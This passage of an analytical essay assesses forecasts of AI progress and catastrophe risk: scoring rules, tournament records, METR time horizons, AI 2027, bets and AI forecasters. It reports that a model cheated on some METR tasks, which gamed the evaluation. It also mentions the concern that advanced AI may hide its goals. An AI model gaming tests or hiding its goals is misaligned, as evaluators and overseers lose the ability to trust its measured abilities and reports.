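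As with LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios, a conditional forecast also doesn't show what effect the event itself would have. A participant might be more worried in a world with strict AI laws because governments would probably have passed them only after something went wrong.

Late answers are the hardest problem to fix, because the most informative questions tend to be about events close to the outcome. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is before 2029, so the question meets one requirement for a narrowing crux. But if the explosion happens, they will learn the answer when they are already in danger.

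OpenAI's record of pretraining loss could provide a question that can be answered sooner. Loss fell fast in 2026, and the decline should continue if AI caused it but slow if OpenAI was only catching up. The two sides could forecast whether loss will fall by at least 0.1 during 2027, provided OpenAI keeps publishing it, and say in advance how each answer would change their odds of an explosion.

An answer that arrives in time may still not affect what anyone does. In the earlier example, a five-year halt was worth its cost if the risk of extinction was above 2.5%. Whatever the evaluators found, Blake's estimate would still be far below that threshold and Yael's far above it. A government that wanted to settle their dispute about a halt would do better to study what the halt would cost and how much of the risk it would remove.

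## Scoring the forecasts that have come due

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, but many forecasts for 2025 and 2026 have come due. Scoring these shows who expected recent events. It helps us judge whom to believe about catastrophe only to the extent that a person's short-run and long-run views are connected.

### Scores and trust

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For each forecast, we take the probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. Suppose Lena gave 80% to an event that happened and 30% to one that didn't. Her score is

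(0.2² + 0.3²) / 2 = 0.065.

Marc gave the same events 60% and 10%, and scored 0.085. He did better on the second event but lost more on the first. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If Lena thinks an event is 70% likely, she can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she claims to be certain.

Short records depend a lot on luck. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, five made at about 80% and five at about 20%. If such probabilities are exactly right and the events are independent, the expected score is 0.16. But there is a 12% chance that four or more of the ten will have the less likely outcome, which would give the forecaster a worse score than saying 50% every time.

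We can use Bayes' rule to decide how far a result should shift our trust from one group to another. We multiply the odds that a group has the better model of the world by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that group gave to what happened divided by the probability the other group gave. Suppose one group gave an event 40%, the other gave it 10%, and it happened. The ratio is four, so even trust becomes 80 to 20. If the event had not happened, the ratio would have been 60 to 90, and trust would have moved only to 40 to 60.

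Now suppose the first group puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 20% and the second at 0.12%. These are the medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, its account of the 2023 study. With even trust, the average of the two is 10%. After the shift it is

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 0.12% = 16%.

The institute counted the worried participants as domain experts, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Readers might therefore be inclined to adjust their trust in the two groups based on how experts and superforecasters did on earlier questions.

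### The first results from the 2022 tournament

The 2022 tournament provides such a record. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses the forecasts, and its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

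| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

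If we treat each row as a yes-or-no forecast, superforecasters have a Brier score of 0.82 and experts 0.58, both far worse than they would have scored by always saying 50%.

The experts were less wrong than the other group, but how much more we should trust them depends on whether the four results count as separate evidence. All four followed from the same surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, so counting them as one event is probably more accurate. The groups' average probabilities were 24.6% and 9.7%, a ratio of 2.5, which moves even trust to about 72 to 28 in the experts' favor. If we instead treat the results as separate evidence, we multiply the four ratios and get about 65, which moves even trust to 98 to 2.

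The superforecasters came closer on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 tonnes from the superforecasters and 600,000 from the experts. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts may have been more accurate on AI because they understood it better, or because they expect technology in general to move quickly.

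Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

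The institute also tested whether more accurate forecasters hold different views about the distant future, and found no sign that they do. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. The test could have missed a modest relationship because it used so few questions, and even fewer about AI, but nobody can cite the tournament as evidence that the better forecasters agree with them.

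More forecasts come due in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would multiply the odds in the experts' favour by nine, while a "no" would multiply the odds in the superforecasters' favour by only 99/91, or about 1.09. A long run of uneventful years can therefore do little to vindicate sceptics on questions of this kind, because the other side also expected most of those years to be uneventful.

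### Whether trust carries over to 2100

The move from 10% to 16% is justified only if each group's short-run and long-run views come from the same model of the world. Sometimes they do. For example, someone who thinks AI is harmless because language models will never reason well should reconsider after an AI wins a gold medal at the Olympiad. But the medal doesn't count against the view that AI will reason brilliantly and people will keep it under control, even if someone who holds that view guessed the date of the medal wrong.

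If we think there is only an even chance that the two kinds of forecast are connected, trust should move halfway, to 65 to 35, and the risk estimate becomes 13%. If they are unconnected, the estimate stays at 10%.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how badly the calculation can mislead. In 2023 the sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of such a success by 2030, and the worried group gave it 10%. If we start by trusting both groups equally, the rule shifts our trust to one third for the worried group and two thirds for the sceptics, which lowers the estimated risk of catastrophe from 10% to about 7%. Few people would consider AI's greatest success in mathematics a reason to worry less. The sceptics had been more optimistic about AI in mathematics, but they had other reasons for expecting humanity to survive.

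How much we trust each group at the start also matters less than it might seem, because a mixture of 20% and 0.12% comes nearly all from the higher figure. The mixture falls to 1% only if we trust the sceptics about 22 times as much as the worried group. To justify that, the sceptics would have to do much better on a series of independent forecasts, but the two groups gave very similar answers to most questions about the near future.

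It is better to apply a forecasting record only to the step it tests. Someone could rely on the experts for the pace of progress on benchmarks and on economists for adoption, but on neither for the chance that people lose control of AI, because no one has a record of forecasting that.

### Dwarkesh Patel and the mathematics results

Patel did roughly this in November 2026, when he brought his date for superintelligence forward to 2030, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics.

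Patel's probabilities are unknown, but suppose the mathematics results moved him from a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2030 to 60%. His odds would have risen sixfold, from 1:4 to 3:2. To justify that, he would have to think the results six times as likely in a world that gets superintelligence by 2030 as in one that doesn't. Someone who expected AI to succeed at mathematics early regardless, because a computer can check the answers, would put the ratio much closer to one.

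Patel's argument that AI research, like mathematics, rewards tireless search supports the higher ratio, while METR's failure to get useful evaluations from AI models supports a lower one. His update is reasonable for the parts of AI research that resemble mathematics, but extending it to the rest would require further evidence.

The mathematics results also led another forecaster, Robert de Neufville, to revise his view, and his revision is easier to assess because he had given a reason for his doubt beforehand. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he recalls that a year earlier he had doubted that language models could compete with the best human forecasters, partly because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. He dropped that reason once they solved important open problems in mathematics. He has an interest in the conclusion because he works with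 Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, but anyone who had written down the same objection would have had to withdraw it.

### LEAP's forecasts of the time horizon

In the spring of 2026, LEAP's panelists forecast a stricter version of METR's time horizon, which requires AI to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, fits a curve relating an AI system's chance of success to that time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 80%.

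When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a measurement of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That passed the public's forecast and almost reached the other two, with nearly eight months of the year left.

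The experts' figure implies a doubling about every seven months, the average pace since 2019. But Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's current estimate as a doubling every 129 days. At that rate, AI would go from about 3 hours to 8 in six months. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would reach 8 hours at 80% success, the median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. All three answers imply a sharp slowdown.

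Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's own staff, made the same kind of mistake. In January, her median forecast for the 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative.

The current answer is harder to determine. METR warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its task set contains too few long tasks. In early October, Mythos Preview still had the longest published 80% horizon, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.7 hours, which includes every group's median forecast. METR could not produce a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Its 50% horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those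 attempts are excluded, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, gives new measurements with longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He doesn't give the success rate. If it is METR's usual 50%, the 50% horizon is about 40 hours, at the edge of what Cotra had thought likely in January. The 80% horizon of earlier models was between a tenth and a quarter of their 50% horizon, so it would now be 4 to 10 hours. LEAP's forecasts for the end of the year were therefore probably too low, perhaps by a factor of two or three.

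Equal ratios on this scale may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth in earlier years came from moving through this 2-to-30-minute range. This weakens the case for extrapolating from the whole curve, but it makes the recent growth, at longer tasks, more impressive.

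### Grading *AI 2027*

Readers began assessing *AI 2027* within months of its publication, and their assessments have changed over time. In August 2025, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong page, that OpenAI's new GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes. Another reader replied that the scenario's accelerating curve implied a horizon of four hours by the end of the year, and doubted that any model could improve on GPT-5 eightfold by then. A third pointed out that AI scored 75% on a test of fixing software bugs, below the scenario's forecast of 85% for that month.

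The doubter was right about 2025, when the best 80% horizon for a newly released model was 66 minutes. But the following spring, Mythos Preview had a horizon more than seven times GPT-5's. The scenario's writers likewise found in February 2026 that progress was at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, then found in November that AI's contribution to research was about five months ahead of schedule. Anyone who had declared the scenario refuted or confirmed at either point would soon have had to reconsider.

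A forecast's score also depends on the measure used. Naam compares the scenario with what OpenAI and Google report about their own staff's use of AI, and finds that the scenario overstates the length of tasks AI can do at 80% success by a factor of more than 100. The gap widened during 2026. For 1 September, an extrapolation of METR's trend gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one from Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam's critics reply that some of the tasks in the companies' data may be impossible, or that Anthropic, which has published less, may be far ahead.

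Both measurements can be correct, since real work is messier than benchmark tasks. The scenario's central claim is about how much AI speeds up research, so the companies' own work is the more relevant setting. But a 12-minute horizon can still produce a large speed-up if researchers can hand over hundreds of tasks of that length a day. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR examined the speed-up itself and found it large, so that assessment deserves more weight than either horizon, even though most of its best evidence is redacted.

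### Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts and the problem of politics

The forecasts in Kokotajlo's earlier story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, have now all come due, and Nardo (2026) reviews them in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. In 2021 Kokotajlo predicted that programs built to predict text would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves as they reasoned, then act as agents and work in teams. He also predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, and that chatbots would talk about their feelings while companies shaped what they said. Nardo counts all of these predictions as right.

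The failed forecasts were mostly about politics and culture. Kokotajlo expected a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological zones, with censorship and personalised feeds sorting people into bubbles. He also expected AI to shift people's political opinions, and has since said he was "probably just wrong about this". *AI 2027* was similarly weak on politics. It predicted that China would bring its AI companies and computing power under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

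No one can calculate a Brier score for these stories, because Kokotajlo didn't attach probabilities to the individual claims. A count of hits and misses also depends on how a reader divides a story into claims and how generously they read each one. A fairer test would compare each claim with what a well-informed person would have predicted in 2021. By that standard, Kokotajlo would deserve a great deal of credit for predicting that chatbots would write out their reasoning, but very little for predicting that AI would get better at language.

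Nardo argues from this record that until mid-2026, how AI would go was mostly a technical matter, and people could beat conventional opinion simply by extending straight lines on logarithmic graphs. In Nardo's view, the outcome now depends increasingly on how the public responds to warnings, who influences President Trump's views on AI, whether the United States and China negotiate, and whether job losses provoke a populist backlash. These questions have no such lines to extend, so Nardo concludes that the people with the best records have lost much of their advantage.

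As further evidence, Nardo notes that forecasts are getting vaguer. Kokotajlo spent a weekend writing a single definite story about the next five years. Four years later, he and a team spent months on *AI 2027*, which looked only two years ahead and gave broad ranges of dates and two endings. The world may have become harder to predict, but the forecasters may also have learned to admit how uncertain they already were.

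The main argument is sound for people whose record is in technology, but it doesn't show that nobody can forecast politics. Superforecasters earned their reputation largely on political questions that were resolved within about a year. They may be the better guides to whether Congress passes a law next summer, even though they did worse on AI benchmarks. The hard case is a political question several years away that depends on how capable AI has become by then. According to Nardo, the AI Futures Project treats the political response as external to its models. If so, its probabilities are most useful as conditional forecasts, and readers have to add their own view of politics.

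### Bets and markets

A public bet gives people a reason to be careful, and a prediction market lets thousands of people bet at once. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. Prediction markets work well for events a few weeks or months away, but badly for the questions that divide the worried from the sceptics. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) make a similar complaint about forecasting tournaments in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They argue that tournaments rely on quick feedback, while questions about existential risk offer slow feedback and few good substitutes for the long-run outcome.

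A contract that pays only if everyone is dead is worth nothing to a buyer, even one who thinks extinction is 90% likely, because nobody would be alive to collect. Its price would be near zero whatever people believed.

The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay first. Suppose Nora puts the chance of extinction by the end of 2040 at 20%, and Omar puts it near zero. Omar gives Nora $100 today, and she promises to repay him at the end of 2040 if they are both still alive. Omar could earn 5% interest on his money elsewhere, so he wants at least $198 back. Nora sees a 20% chance that she will never have to repay him, so she is willing to promise up to $198 / 0.8, or about $247. Both would accept any repayment between those two amounts.

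In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would end the world by 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if it did not.

But a bet of this kind is a loan. Nora's highest offer amounts to 6.7% interest, less than two percentage points above what Omar could earn elsewhere. Ordinary doubts about whether Nora will repay could easily outweigh that difference. If thousands of people traded such loans, we would learn more from the interest rate about the borrowers' credit than about AI.

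Distant dates also distort market prices, even if everyone survives to collect. At 5% interest, $1 in 2100 is worth less than 3 cents today. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens in 2100 should therefore cost under 3 cents even if the event is certain, so prices for all probabilities from 0% to 100% fall within that range. Wrong prices also persist because correcting them earns so little. If a contract on something that cannot happen by 2040 sells for 5 cents, a trader who bets against it ties up 95 cents for 14 years to earn 5 cents, a return of less than 0.4% a year. Paying interest on deposits would largely solve this, though traders would still mainly be guessing what later traders will think.

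Bets work better on cruxes that will be settled within a few years, such as whether pretraining loss will keep falling or whether an evaluator will find dangerous abilities.

### How good AI forecasters are

AI systems have become strong forecasters. Metaculus, the forecasting site, regularly compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A negative score means the bots lost, and zero means the teams did equally well. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* for 2026. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), they scored −0.26, a gap so small that it could easily be luck.

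Human professionals still took the top four individual places in the summer ranking, though bots now hold four of the top ten, up from one. Adding more bots to a team did not help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, whereas in the 2022 tournament, combining everyone's forecasts made them much more accurate. Weak bots probably share many of the same errors.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports a similar result on its own test. Several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and the best, from the company Cassi AI, ranks above their median on questions taken from prediction markets. The institute warns that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them.

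Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* presses that objection. The superforecasters in the comparison mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to their usual method. Many of the questions, such as whether a month will be the warmest July on record, depend more on looking up data than on judgment. AI may also be copying the market price. When the institute showed GPT-4.5 that price, the model's forecasts correlated with it at 0.994. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the matter, and its remark that Metaculus' professionals win by a large margin was out of date by the spring. But *The copier line* independently supports the point about copying. It finds that 442 of 527 forecasters on the test did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

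Makers of AI forecasters offer profits as evidence of their systems' skill. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believes him, but people whose systems lose money are less likely to mention their results. As of the summer, the best AI systems seem to forecast short-run questions about as well as strong human teams, and much faster and more cheaply.

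### Whether AI could act as a neutral judge

If both sides accepted an AI system's forecasts, they could ask it for the probability of catastrophe and for every conditional forecast leading up to it. The system might seem fairer than any human panel because it would have no career in AI safety and no reputation as a sceptic. It could also rate thousands of possible cruxes, while the 2023 study covered 37.

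AI forecasters, like people, have no track record on questions about the distant future, though. Alexander asked two of them how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. One answered 7% and the other 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. The forecasts agree closely, but nobody will know for years whether all three are wrong. On extinction, AI forecasters have no meaningful market price to use, and their training text already contains the disputed estimates.

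The systems are also not neutral in origin. Most run on models from companies whose business depends on the answer, so a sceptic of those companies could fairly question the forecasts. If the worried side is right that advanced AI may hide its goals, they should be especially wary of a system's forecast of the danger from AI.

Researchers could give AI a long-run forecasting record by training a model only on text written before, say, 1990, and having it forecast events up to 2020. They could then score thousands of thirty-year forecasts at once, which they can't do for any living person. They would have to keep later information out of the training data, and would have far less text to train on than today's models use. The results would show whether skill at short-run questions carries over to distant ones at all, though they would not test forecasts of extinction.

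In the meantime, AI forecasters can do more modest work that both sides can check. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes predictions by three AI systems, with their written reasons, beside those of experts and the Metaculus community. Kokotajlo and Erdil could use such systems to draft precise questions about the next year of AI research and make a first forecast for each. The two could then record where their own forecasts are higher or lower.
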